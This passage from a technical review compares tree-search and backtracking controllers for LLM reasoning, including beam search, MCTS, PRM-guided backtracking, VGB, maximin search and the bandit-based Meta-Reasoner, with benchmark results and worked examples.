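Beam search and MCTS are hard to compare because the amount of compute each uses depends on its settings. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) compared them with the same token budget on the hardest level of MATH-500, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator. The MCTS variant it tested adjusts how widely it explores based on how many tokens it has left.

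| Tokens per problem | Beam search | Budget-aware MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32.8% | 66.2% |
| 20,000 | 53.7% | 69.9% |
| 30,000 | 59.7% | 71.1% |

The beam search result came from a single run, and its settings used many tokens. The search kept five prefixes and wrote ten continuations of each, or 50 new steps for every step of depth. If a step takes 50 tokens, a budget of 10,000 tokens covers about four steps of depth, so many of the searches probably ended before they reached an answer. A narrower beam might have done much better at that budget.

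*Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) also found that MCTS used fewer tokens than beam search, with slightly higher accuracy. The difference in token use was larger when the search stopped at the first solution that scored above a threshold. MCTS benefits more from this rule because it completes solutions one after another, while beam search extends all its prefixes together.

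### The case against tree search

The most thorough negative result comes from *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (October 2025). Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi tested the main search rules on 23 problem sets, from grade-school arithmetic to the AIME. They used one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) | Searches that reached an answer |
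|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, by last step score | 72.7% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Greedy, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 | 97.9% |
| Greedy, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 | 98.2% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% | 210 | 96.5% |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 | 97.8% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 | 52.7% |

Beam search and MCTS were not significantly less accurate than best-of-8, but beam search generated about 2.5 times as many tokens and MCTS 11 times as many. With as many tokens as beam search used, best-of-N could have sampled around 20 solutions instead of 8. Only greedy search with six candidates used fewer tokens than best-of-8, and it scored about a point lower.

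Best-first search failed mainly because almost half of its searches never reached an answer, probably because it drops a long solution as soon as it scores lower than some short, untested prefix. But the survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites other work in which a properly scaled best-first search was competitive with more complex methods.

One set of multiple-choice science and engineering questions lowered the average for MCTS, which scored 31.7 percent on it, compared with 74.0 for best-of-8. Without that set, MCTS would have averaged 73.0 percent and best-of-8 72.6. MCTS also solved 15 of the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, while best-of-8 solved 9, or 12 when it ranked solutions by the product of their step scores. MCTS may therefore help on hard problems, but it used 11 times as much compute.

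Cinquin and colleagues also tried a greedy search that varies how many next steps it samples. It keeps sampling while the expected improvement in the best score exceeds a fixed cost, which applies the value-of-computation rule to a single choice. This helps only if higher-scoring steps are better steps. The two versions averaged 70.5 and 71.4 percent, no better than sampling six candidates every time.

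### Why early scores are less useful

At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 79.8 percent of problems, but the PRM selected a correct solution about seven percentage points less often. To find out where the PRM's scores went wrong, Cinquin and colleagues measured the correlation between the scores and the correctness of the final answer. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

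This favors best-of-N, which makes a single choice using the most informative scores. A beam search through nine steps makes nine choices, most of them using weaker scores, and it cannot recover a prefix it has deleted. If each choice had a 5 percent chance of deleting the last prefix that could still succeed, only 63 percent of searches would still have such a prefix after all nine. The team's version of MCTS used only the scores of finished solutions, which may explain why it had the best average rank among the tree searches.

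The team concludes that the PRM estimates the value of a prefix poorly and gets worse further from the end. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because even a perfect verifier's correlation with the final result would be lower further from the end. Suppose that, ten steps before the end, half of the prefixes have a value of 0.8 and the other half 0.4. A verifier that gave these values exactly would have a correlation of only 0.41 with the final result, because the remaining steps could still succeed or fail. Its correlation would be 1 at the end of the solution.

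The type of verifier may matter too. The Qwen team trained this PRM to detect wrong steps, so a correct first step on a very hard problem should get a high score even if the generator will probably fail later. Cinquin and colleagues tested only this pair of models. They expect the result to hold for other PRMs with the same weaknesses, but a PRM trained to predict value might guide a search better.

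### Why the results disagree

The quality of the scores explains much of the disagreement. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) ran the same beam search with the same generators and changed only how it scored prefixes, using either a PRM or perplexity, which measures how well the generator predicts its own text.

| Generator | Change with PRM scores | Change with perplexity scores |
|---|---|---|
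| Mistral | +8.9 | −3.9 |
| Llama | +6.2 | −5.4 |
| Qwen | +3.4 | about 0 |

The figures are changes in percentage points when the beam widened from one prefix to four. The widest gap between generators also suggests a second factor, how much room the generator leaves for improvement. With the PRM, Mistral started at 42.3 percent and gained the most, while Qwen started at 71.7 percent and gained the least. Cinquin and colleagues used a strong generator, and on 7 of their 23 problem sets best-of-8 already scored above 90 percent.

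Tasks also differ in how early a bad choice shows. In the Game of 24, a few trial calculations can often reveal a dead end after the first step, but an unpromising approach to a long mathematical problem may look fine for many steps. Tasks without checkable answers are harder still. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model judge guided beam search by predicting how good each partial response could become. Larger budgets helped, but with Llama-3.1-8B on science questions the search did worse than writing one response. Results from choosing among finished responses improved consistently as the number of responses grew.

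Reasoning models are also a difficult case for beam search. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy fell sharply for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam was wider than two, and that wider beams didn't help gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-32B. Results are better when the controller uses beam search to manage many long solutions at once. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) started 256 solutions per problem and replaced weak ones with new branches from stronger ones. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this scored 3.3 points higher on the 2025 AIME, a difference of one problem, than a method that used the same scorer but only removed weak solutions.

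Different ways of counting cost make the disagreement harder to resolve. Some studies count finished solutions, others count generated tokens, and many leave out the verifier. Wei and colleagues propose a common estimate of the computation for one problem:

cost ≈ 2 × *P*₁ × *T*₁ + 2 × *P*₂ × *T*₂ + external checks

*P*₁ and *T*₁ are the generator's parameter and token counts, and *P*₂ and *T*₂ are the verifier's. The smallest rStar-Math system scored 87.8 percent on MATH with a generator of 1.5 billion parameters, but its verifier had 7 billion. If the verifier reads every token the generator writes, the formula puts its share of the computation at about 82 percent. Wei and colleagues suggest using 20 to 30 percent for evaluation.

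A 2026 survey concludes that nobody can fairly compare the published systems at equal compute, because many papers don't report how much compute the verifier uses and the generators range from about 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The survey therefore doesn't settle which search rule is best. A fair ranking would require rerunning all the methods under the same conditions.

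## Backtracking when the verifier is sometimes wrong

A controller that follows one solution at a time has to decide when to backtrack, how many steps to delete, and how many times to retry from the same point. The best choices depend on how often the verifier is wrong and which kind of error it makes.

### When, how far and how often

The simplest rule is to backtrack when the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold. This suits a verifier that scores the correctness of the steps so far. It works badly if the score is a value, meaning an estimate of the chance of reaching a correct answer from the current step. On a hard problem, that value may be low even when every step so far is correct, and the controller would then reject every step. A large drop in value is a better signal in that case.

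The verifier may also flag an error late. Suppose the generator makes a mistake in step 6, but the verifier first flags a problem at step 8. If the controller deletes only step 8, the mistake stays in the prefix and new versions of step 8 will probably fail too. If it deletes everything from step 4 onward, it removes the mistake, but the generator has to rewrite two correct steps. A generator that gets 95 percent of its steps right would introduce a new error into those two steps about 10 percent of the time. Going back too far is therefore usually less harmful than not going back far enough, and a controller could go back one step further after each failed round of retries.

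Each retry is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong step. The table is for a hypothetical verifier that catches 80 percent of wrong steps and judges each attempt independently.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of accepting a wrong step, if the generator always gets it wrong | Chance of writing at least one right step, if the generator gets it right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
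| 5 | 67% | 83% |
| 8 | 83% | 94% |

A high retry limit helps when the generator can sometimes write the step correctly, but otherwise more retries mostly raise the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong step.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Backtracking can fail because the verifier picks the wrong step or because the generator can't write a better one. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words alphabetically and tracking shuffled objects. Human annotators, who agreed almost perfectly, marked the first mistake in most of the solutions, and a program marked the rest. GPT-4, the best of the five language models tested, correctly located the first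 mistake or reported that there was none in only 52.9 percent of cases.

To test correction, the team supplied the true location of the first mistake. The controller deleted that step and everything after it. PaLM 2 then wrote up to eight replacements for the deleted step at temperature 1, and the controller chose one that differed from the original. PaLM 2 finished the solution at temperature 0, as in its first attempt.

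| Task | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed from a random location | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 68% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 87% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 76% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 10.6% | – |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 73% |

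On most tasks, going back to a random step fixed about half as many answers as going back to the mistake, so part of the benefit came from trying again and the rest from knowing where the mistake was.

The break-even accuracy in the last column is calculated from the columns of fixed and spoiled answers. If the generator is more accurate than this, backtracking spoils more answers than it fixes. For shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that backtracking would raise accuracy to 68.6 percent for a generator that starts at 50 percent, but lower it to 92.8 percent for one that starts at 99 percent. The spoiled answers came from solutions that had reached the right answer despite a mistake. A better generator would probably write fewer such solutions, so the true break-even points may be higher. The rates of spoiled answers are also rough, because they come from fewer than 100 solutions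 per task.

The team then simulated verifiers that found the true location some of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one. On most tasks, once the verifier was right about 60 to 70 percent of the time, backtracking fixed a larger percentage of wrong answers than it spoiled of right ones. Comparing those percentages directly assumes the generator is right half the time, so a stronger generator would need a more accurate verifier.

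GPT-4 and a small classifier both fell short of that range. The team trained the classifier on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth. It found the right location in 6 to 38 percent of cases, although it beat a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks.

Newer models are better at finding errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) retested reasoning models on the same puzzles and concluded that they have an emerging ability to identify their own errors. However, the puzzles are artificial and the mistakes in them are unambiguous. On the competition problems in Hard2Verify, even strong models miss many wrong steps.

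### Regenerating a rejected step

A controller can also act on each verdict during the solution, before later steps build on an error. Ma and colleagues built an early system of this kind in 2023, in which a step-level reward model guides a greedy search that can backtrack. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists their method as a greedy search for mathematics.

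In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined a simple backtracking rule with a more elaborate verifier. They first trained the generator to divide its reasoning into "chunks" that each serve a single purpose. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, solutions averaged 6.8 chunks, compared with 9.9 steps when split at blank lines. After each chunk, the verifier writes an analysis and gives a verdict. If it rejects the chunk, the controller deletes it and the generator tries again from the same point, up to five times.

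The verifier's training labels came from 16 rollouts after each chunk. One version of the labels, Rel-Ratio, compares the success rate after a chunk with the rate before it. With a threshold of 0.8, a fall from 60 to 55 percent passes because the ratio is 0.92, but a fall from 60 to 40 percent doesn't. Producing the labels took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs. The verifier was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever its verdict matched the label.

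When positive labels made up 56.5 percent of the training data instead of 50 percent, the verifier accepted steps too readily, and its ProcessBench score fell from 60.5 to 47.9. Removing the written analysis lowered the score by the same amount.

The next table shows what the verifier added on MATH-500. The "scoring" verifier learned from the same kind of labels but outputs a verdict without analysis.

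| Generator | Verifier | Accuracy | Tokens kept | Tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | none | 44.7% | 616 | 0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | scoring | 50.4% | 596 | 476 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | StepWiser | 51.9% | 596 | 885 |
| 7 billion parameters | none | 73.3% | 610 | 0 |
| 7 billion parameters | scoring | 76.7% | 641 | 220 |
| 7 billion parameters | StepWiser | 79.0% | 653 | 295 |

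With StepWiser, the larger generator wrote about 55 percent more tokens than without a verifier, and the smaller one wrote 2.4 times as many. These counts exclude the verifier's own analyses. The baseline is a single solution with no retries, so the table doesn't show whether backtracking beats using the same computation to generate several complete solutions. Under the same backtracking rule, the better verifier improved results by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

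This controller deletes only the newest chunk, so it can't remove an error that the verifier notices late.

### Checking steps with a logic solver

If the verifier's judgment is the weak point, a conventional program can do part of the checking. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for logic puzzles, science questions and tax law. In each step, the generator has to state the facts it uses, any background assumptions, and the conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into formal logic, and Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of statements can all be true, checks the result.

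Suppose the facts are "Alex is a zumpus" and "every zumpus is a yumpus", and the conclusion is "Alex is a yumpus". The solver adds the opposite of the conclusion, "Alex is not a yumpus", and looks for a way to make all three statements true. There is none, so the conclusion follows.

Each step's score combines the solver's result with a check that the step's facts come from the problem and its assumptions are acceptable. GPT-4o-mini does part of this check. The solver's part of the score is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the solver refutes the conclusion or the translation keeps failing. If the solver can't decide, the step gets partial credit. The controller backtracks if the new step scores below 0.8 or the solution's average score falls below 0.5. It sends the generator the accepted steps and a short explanation of the failure, taken from the log of the check.

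The generator gets two retries at each position. If both fail, the controller accepts the highest-scoring candidate so that the solution can continue. The threshold for the average score matters only after such a forced acceptance, because every other accepted step has scored at least 0.8. Even then, the controller regenerates the newest step, although an earlier one caused the low average.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight benchmarks. Average final-answer accuracy rose for all seven, by 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, going from 70.7 to 78.5 percent, but on one reading-comprehension benchmark its accuracy fell from 61.9 to 54.6 percent.

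The share of problems that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly with every step verified rose from 21.5 to 46.6 percent. This is weaker evidence than final-answer accuracy, because the system regenerates steps that fail the solver's check and the measure counts steps that pass the same kind of check. The solver is dependable, but GPT-4o-mini can mistranslate a step, causing a valid step to fail or an invalid one to pass. A valid deduction can also pass when it is irrelevant to the question.

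The team compared this controller with beam search and Monte Carlo tree search on the tax-law benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, simple backtracking got the most answers right (73.2 percent, against 72.1 for tree search and 69.1 for beam search). With Llama-3.1-8B the order was reversed, with beam search at 65.4 percent and backtracking at 63.6. Simple backtracking produced a higher share of verifiable steps with both models, perhaps because the generator received the reason for each failure immediately.

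The logs of failed and corrected steps can also be used to train models to backtrack on their own, an approach *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) tried on number puzzles.

### How small errors grow with length

These systems use thresholds and retry limits that their designers chose by hand. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) derives a backtracking rule from theory. It considers a system that samples solutions rather than searching for the best one. Ideally, the system would produce only correct solutions, each in proportion to how often the generator writes it. If the verifier gave the exact value of every prefix, the system could do this without backtracking. It would multiply the probability of each next step by the value of the resulting prefix, and sample in proportion to the products.

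They show with a small example why this breaks down when the values are slightly wrong. A generator writes strings of the letters a, b and c, choosing each letter with probability 1/3. A string is correct if it contains no c. A prefix without a c therefore has a value of (2/3)^*r* when *r* letters remain. Correct strings should contain equal numbers of a's and b's on average.

If the verifier overvalues every prefix that ends in *a* by 20 percent, forward sampling weights *a* at 1.2 and *b* at 1, so it picks *a* 54.5 percent of the time (1.2/2.2) instead of 50 percent.

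In a string of 100 letters, this produces an average of 54.5 a's instead of 50. The number of a's in correct strings has a standard deviation of 5, so the bias is about 0.9 standard deviations. In a string of 400 letters, the average is 218 instead of 200 and the standard deviation is 10, so the bias is 1.8 standard deviations. The bias grows in proportion to the length of the string, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. For long enough strings, the output hardly overlaps with what the system should produce, even though the verifier is no less accurate at each step.

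All these strings are still correct, and only their mix is wrong. Another example from the paper shows a loss of quality. The generator writes random zeros and ones, and strings with more ones earn a higher reward. In the ideal mix, each digit is a one about 73 percent of the time. The verifier is accurate but one step late, so its score for a prefix ignores the newest digit. Forward sampling therefore gets no guidance and writes ones only half the time. The verifier's score reflects each digit one step later, when only a system that can backtrack can still use it.

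### A random walk that goes back

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, treats generation as a random walk on the tree of prefixes. At each move it can add a step or delete the last one, with these weights:

- **Going back:** the estimated value of the current prefix.
- **Adding a particular step:** the generator's probability for that step, multiplied by the estimated value of the prefix that results.

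The algorithm divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get a probability. It pauses on half its turns, which the mathematical analysis requires. The walk can't go back from an empty prefix, and from a complete solution it can only go back.

The table shows the rule applied to the letters example, away from the start and end of the string. The weights are multiples of the current prefix's true value, and pauses are left out.

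| Prefix ends in | Weight for going back | Weight for adding a | Weight for adding b | Weight for adding c | Chance of going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 52% |
| b | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 48% |

The walk still adds *a* more often than *b*, but it also deletes *a* more often, which offsets the bias. The same rule uses the late information in the example with zeros and ones. Away from the ends, the walk backtracks about 65 percent of the time after a zero and 41 percent of the time after a one.

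Although a higher score makes the walk more likely to go back, the walk still samples complete solutions in exactly the right proportions if the final reward is exact. In the long run, it moves between two neighboring prefixes equally often in each direction, at a rate proportional to the generator's probability of the longer prefix times that prefix's estimated value. A complete solution has only one neighbor, so the time the walk spends there is proportional to the generator's probability of that solution times its final reward. The estimates for shorter prefixes don't affect the proportions among complete solutions.

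Errors in the estimates still affect how long this takes. The main theorem assumes that the final reward is exact and that every other estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For solutions of *H* steps, the walk then needs a number of moves that grows roughly as

*H*² × (1 + ε)⁴

to bring the mix of complete solutions as close to the ideal as desired, apart from logarithmic factors. With the 20 percent error in the example, the second factor is about 2. If the estimates can be off by a factor of 2, it is 16.

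A walk that goes forward and back about equally often needs on the order of *H*² moves to cover a distance of *H*, so growth with the square of the length is expected. The walk may also stop at an incomplete prefix. The theorem guarantees a complete solution only with a probability of at least about 1 in 8(1 + ε)*H*, so the system may have to run the walk many times. The total number of moves then grows as *H*³, and doubling the length multiplies it by about eight. A modified walk that stays longer at complete solutions reduces this to *H*², which the team suspects may be a limit for algorithms of this kind.

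VGB removes the bias but needs many more steps than forward sampling, which takes only *H*. It still requires far less computation than sampling whole solutions and rejecting the wrong ones. In the letters example, a random string of 100 letters avoids c with probability (2/3)^100, so rejection would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts.

The assumptions are hard to meet in mathematics. An exact final reward is available when a program can test the result, as with some code and formal proofs, but not for a problem whose answer nobody knows. Without an exact reward, the mix can't converge to the ideal one, although another theorem shows that errors still don't build up with length in the same way.

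The bound on the estimates is also strict because it limits relative errors. If a prefix has a true value of 0.01 and the verifier gives it 0.0001, the absolute error is less than one percentage point, but the score is too low by a factor of 100. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that a bound on absolute errors isn't enough for any efficient algorithm to give a useful guarantee. They also have a version for estimates whose relative errors are small on average. The computation it needs grows as *H*⁵, and it guarantees only that the system doesn't make most good solutions much rarer than they should be.

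The experiments used bracket strings, code tests and short pieces of text, not mathematics. On strings of 32 brackets, VGB gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than the common alternatives, with a similar number of calls to the generator. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of test lengths better than forward sampling (an error of 69.8 against 92.2), but was no better on the types of data in the tests. When the same model had to write a sentence without the letter e, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent.

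Most of these gains required extra computation. The implementation also stopped at the first complete solution, which saves time but loses the theoretical guarantee. The results support the idea that random backtracking can correct a verifier's errors, but it is still unclear whether the method is worth the extra computation on long mathematical solutions.

### Why search finds lucky scores

Greedy and beam search have a different problem from forward sampling because they always take the highest-scoring prefixes instead of spreading their choices over many. The highest score often belongs to a prefix that the verifier has overrated, and the more bad prefixes there are, the higher the best score among them is likely to be.

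Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyzed this *extreme-value effect* in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a prefix viable if it can still lead to the right answer. In their model, the verifier's score is the true score plus a limited bias and random noise that is independent for each prefix. Greedy search fails when any non-viable prefix outscores all the viable ones.

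The table shows the chance of this for a simple case with no bias. The noise is normally distributed, and the true scores of viable prefixes are higher than those of nonviable prefixes by twice the noise's standard deviation.

| Candidates | Viable candidates | Chance that greedy search picks a non-viable one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 18% |
| 16 | 1 | 41% |
| 64 | 1 | 62% |
| 16 | 4 | 6% |

The verifier would choose wrongly only 8 percent of the time if it compared the viable prefix with a single non-viable one, but it usually chooses wrongly among 64 candidates, even though its scores are no noisier. More candidates help if the number of viable ones grows in proportion, as the last row shows. A verifier is therefore least able to help a weak generator, which writes few viable steps among many bad ones.

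The risk also grows with depth, because every choice can discard the last viable prefix. Joo and Klabjan assume that the noise stays the same or shrinks as the solution gets longer, so the risk grows because there are more choices, not because the scores get less accurate. Beam search is safer because it loses every viable prefix only if enough non-viable ones to fill the beam score higher.

Their theorems cover only searches that can't go back. Backtracking lets a search recover from mistakes, but the verifier can delay recovery by overrating a prefix. The score stays above the threshold, so the controller keeps extending the prefix until a later score reveals the problem.

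### Keeping prefixes that differ

Joo and Klabjan's remedy changes which prefixes the beam keeps. Similar prefixes probably share the same scoring error, so a beam full of near-copies is a bet on a single judgment. Their method, maximin search, chooses a set of prefixes that maximizes

total score − *B* × √(sum of the similarities between all pairs)

The similarities run from 0 to 1 and come from the verifier's hidden states. The sum includes each prefix's similarity to itself, which is 1, and counts each pair of different prefixes twice. The constant *B* reflects how wrong the scores might be, and the method estimates it from how much the scores vary within each solution.

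Suppose the beam has room for two prefixes and *B* is 0.5. Two near-copies score 0.90 and 0.89, for a total of 1.79. Their similarities add up to about 4, so the penalty is 1.0 and the result is 0.79. Pairing the first prefix with an unrelated one that scores 0.70 gives a total of 1.60. Their similarities add up to 2, so the penalty is 0.71 and the result is 0.89. Maximin search therefore keeps the more varied pair, while ordinary beam search would keep the near-copies.

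The name comes from a guarantee about the worst case. If similar prefixes have similar scoring errors, and *B* is a correct upper limit on the size of those errors, the result is the lowest true total the chosen set could have. The guarantee addresses errors that prefixes share, whereas the paper's theorem about lucky scores assumes independent errors, and variety alone doesn't make an independent lucky score less likely.

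The team tested two small generators with a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Generator | Budget (solutions) | Best-of-N | Ordinary beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

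Ordinary beam search did no better than best-of-N in three of the four cases, much as Cinquin and colleagues had found in their wider comparison. Maximin search beat both methods in all four cases. It scored 0.4 to 4.4 points higher than best-of-N and took only about 0.3 percent longer to run than beam search. Across all four benchmarks in the study, it had the best or tied-best result in 14 of 16 comparisons.

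The paper reports an average improvement of 17 to 35 percent over ordinary beam search, but its detailed results show relative gains of only about 3 to 28 percent. The larger averages come mainly from the AIME, where each set has just 30 problems and beam search scored very low. On GSM8K, the differences ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.8.

Another test added random noise to the verifier's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. At a moderate noise level, ordinary beam search lost 12.7 percent of its original accuracy, while maximin search lost 1.4 percent. At three times that level, the losses were 16.9 and 5.4 percent. Maximin search's selection rule could also be combined with a search that backtracks.

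## Controllers that choose a strategy by prompt, rule or bandit

The controllers described so far decide where the generator resumes, but most don't change its instructions. Other controllers also change the instructions, using fixed rules, advice from a prompted language model, or a *bandit* algorithm, which learns by trial and error which of several options works best.

### Two rules for leaving a branch

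Long (2023), in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*, built one of the first systems with a separate checker and controller. Yao and colleagues published their similarly named Tree of Thoughts in the same month. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (2024) distinguishes the two by noting that Long used a separate module to judge partial solutions, while Yao and colleagues had the language model rate its own.

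Long's system solved small Sudoku puzzles with GPT-3.5. In each round, it showed the model a partly filled board and asked for the next step. An ordinary program checked the new board against the rules, and a memory stored every board so that the controller could return to it. The controller had two rules:

- If the new board breaks a rule, go back to the board before it.
- If the board is valid but more than five continuations from it have failed to produce a solution, go back as well.

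The controller's second rule matters because a board can obey all the puzzle's rules so far and still be impossible to complete. For example, in a 3 × 3 puzzle where every row and column must contain 1, 2 and 3, the first row might read 1, 2, blank while the second row ends in 3. The blank must be a 3, but its column already has one. The checker passes this board, and the controller gives up on it only after several failed continuations.

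Long tested ten puzzles of each size. The system solved all ten at 3 × 3, nine at 4 × 4 and eight at 5 × 5, while GPT-3.5 prompted with worked examples solved about half of the puzzles at the two larger sizes. But the prompted model was allowed one reply per puzzle, while Long's system was allowed up to 100 rounds with a perfect check after each, so the experiment doesn't separate the controller's contribution from the benefit of many checked retries.

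Long suspected that the failures came from the controller, which had no way to detect whether a valid board could still be completed. To fix this, Long proposed but did not build a small neural network that would take the recent boards and the checker's verdicts as input, then choose between continuing and going back one or more levels. The network would receive a reward of +1 for a solved puzzle and −1 for a failure.

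### How Meta-Reasoner works

Long's controller reacts to a verdict of valid or invalid. Sui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reasoner*, designed a controller that reads a summary of the work so far and picks a piece of advice. Each round has six parts:

1. The generator writes one new step.
2. A language model condenses the solution so far into a progress report of six or seven sentences.
3. An embedding model, which represents text as a list of numbers, turns the report into features.
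4. The bandit scores every strategy for those features and picks the highest.
5. The generator receives the chosen strategy as an instruction and writes the next step.
6. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores the progress, and the bandit uses this score to update its estimate for the strategy it chose.

In the Game of 24, the report might state that three opening additions all led to dead ends. The bandit might then choose to restart with a different method. Sui and colleagues list seven pairs of diagnosis and strategy:

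| What the report describes | Strategy |
|---|---|
| Too little progress, or a method that isn't working | Restart from scratch and propose alternatives |
| A mistake in an earlier step | Backtrack to the mistake |
| A method that is working | Continue, with specific suggestions |
| Ambiguous or conflicting results | Pause, clarify and reconcile them |
| Overly complicated reasoning | Break the task into smaller ones |
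| Low confidence in some part, or a spreading error | Verify the critical steps |
| Repetition or circular reasoning | Return to an earlier point that worked and explore from there |

People wrote the first three strategies. In the "dynamic" version of the system, a language model can add strategies as it works, and the last four rows show some that it added.

Backtracking in this system is only advice, because the published algorithm adds every new step to the chain and never deletes one. The failed work therefore stays in the generator's context when it tries again. Cheng and colleagues found that models tend to repeat the structure of a wrong solution when it remains in context.

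The reward combines two scores from 0 to 1, one for the correctness of the work so far and one for how well it follows the task's requirements, with a charge for each step. With the default settings, it simplifies to

reward = 0.4 × correctness + 0.4 × adherence − 0.02 × number of steps

A solution with correctness 0.8 and adherence 1 after five steps earns 0.32 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.62. (For the training runs, Sui and colleagues describe a somewhat different mix, with 40 percent for completing the task and smaller shares for progress, efficiency and fit with the strategy.) The formula rates the whole partial solution rather than the change from the last strategy. "Continue" can therefore earn high rewards just because the controller chooses it when the solution is already going well. The features partly correct for this by letting the bandit compare strategies in similar situations, but a reward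 for progress would address it directly.

### How the bandit chooses

Bandit algorithms take their name from slot machines. A gambler facing a row of them has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best and machines that might pay better. A *contextual* bandit also looks at the current situation before each choice. Sui and colleagues use one called LinUCB, which gives each strategy *s* the score

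score(*s*) = *x* · *θ*ₛ + *c* √(*x*ᵀ *A*ₛ⁻¹ *x*)

Here *x* is the list of features and *θ*ₛ is a list of weights learned for the strategy, so the first term is the estimated reward. The matrix *A*ₛ records the situations in which the bandit has tried the strategy. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by the constant *c*, that shrinks as trials accumulate.

Suppose there are only two features, 0.2 for the progress so far and 1.0 because the report mentions an error. Let *c* be 0.2, the value Sui and colleagues used in training. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *A* be *n* + 1 times the identity matrix after *n* trials. The bonus is then 0.2 × √(1.04 / (*n* + 1)).

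| Strategy | Weights | Trials | Estimated reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.9, 0.1 | 24 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Backtrack | 0.3, 0.5 | 15 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Restart | −0.4, 0.5 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.20 | **0.62** |

Backtracking has the higher estimate, but the bandit restarts because it has never tried restarting. If that trial leaves the estimate for restarting at 0.42, the bonus falls to 0.14 and the score to 0.56, so the bandit backtracks the next time the same situation comes up. In the full algorithm, the bonus shrinks mainly for situations similar to those already tried.

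The example gives restarting, the untried strategy, a favorable starting estimate, but Sui and colleagues start each newly invented strategy at zero. Restarting would then score only 0.20, below both alternatives, and remain untried as long as either scored higher. LinUCB with these settings would therefore seldom try an invented strategy. In a later discussion of stability, Sui and colleagues describe a different rule, which explores a new strategy with probability 1/*t* in round *t*. That rule would avoid the problem, but it isn't LinUCB, and it is unclear which rule produced the results.

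The bandit also had little training data, with 50 games for the Game of 24 and 30 questions for each of the other two main benchmarks. The embedding model outputs 1,536 numbers by default, and every strategy needs a weight for each of them. Fifty games of up to 30 rounds yield at most 1,500 rewards, split among all the strategies. The bandit probably learned roughly how well each strategy does on average, but little about when to use it.

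### Meta-Reasoner's results

With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, Meta-Reasoner solved 89 percent of the games and 84.1 percent of the problems from TheoremQA, a set of questions that each apply a theorem. Sui and colleagues published the work in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026 and reported a gain over earlier methods of 9 to 12 percent. In their tests, the next-best method, a tree search called HiAR-ICL, solved 87 percent of the games and 83.5 percent of the TheoremQA problems with the same generator.

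Most of the weak baselines for the Game of 24 seem to come from an older model. Sui and colleagues list GPT-4o-mini at 4 percent with a single chain of thought, 9 percent with a majority vote and 49 percent with the best of 100 chains. They credit these scores to Yao and colleagues, who got them with GPT-4. For Tree of Thoughts, their results table gives 32 and 65 percent, but their discussion cites a rise from 45 to 74 percent, which matches the GPT-4 experiments.

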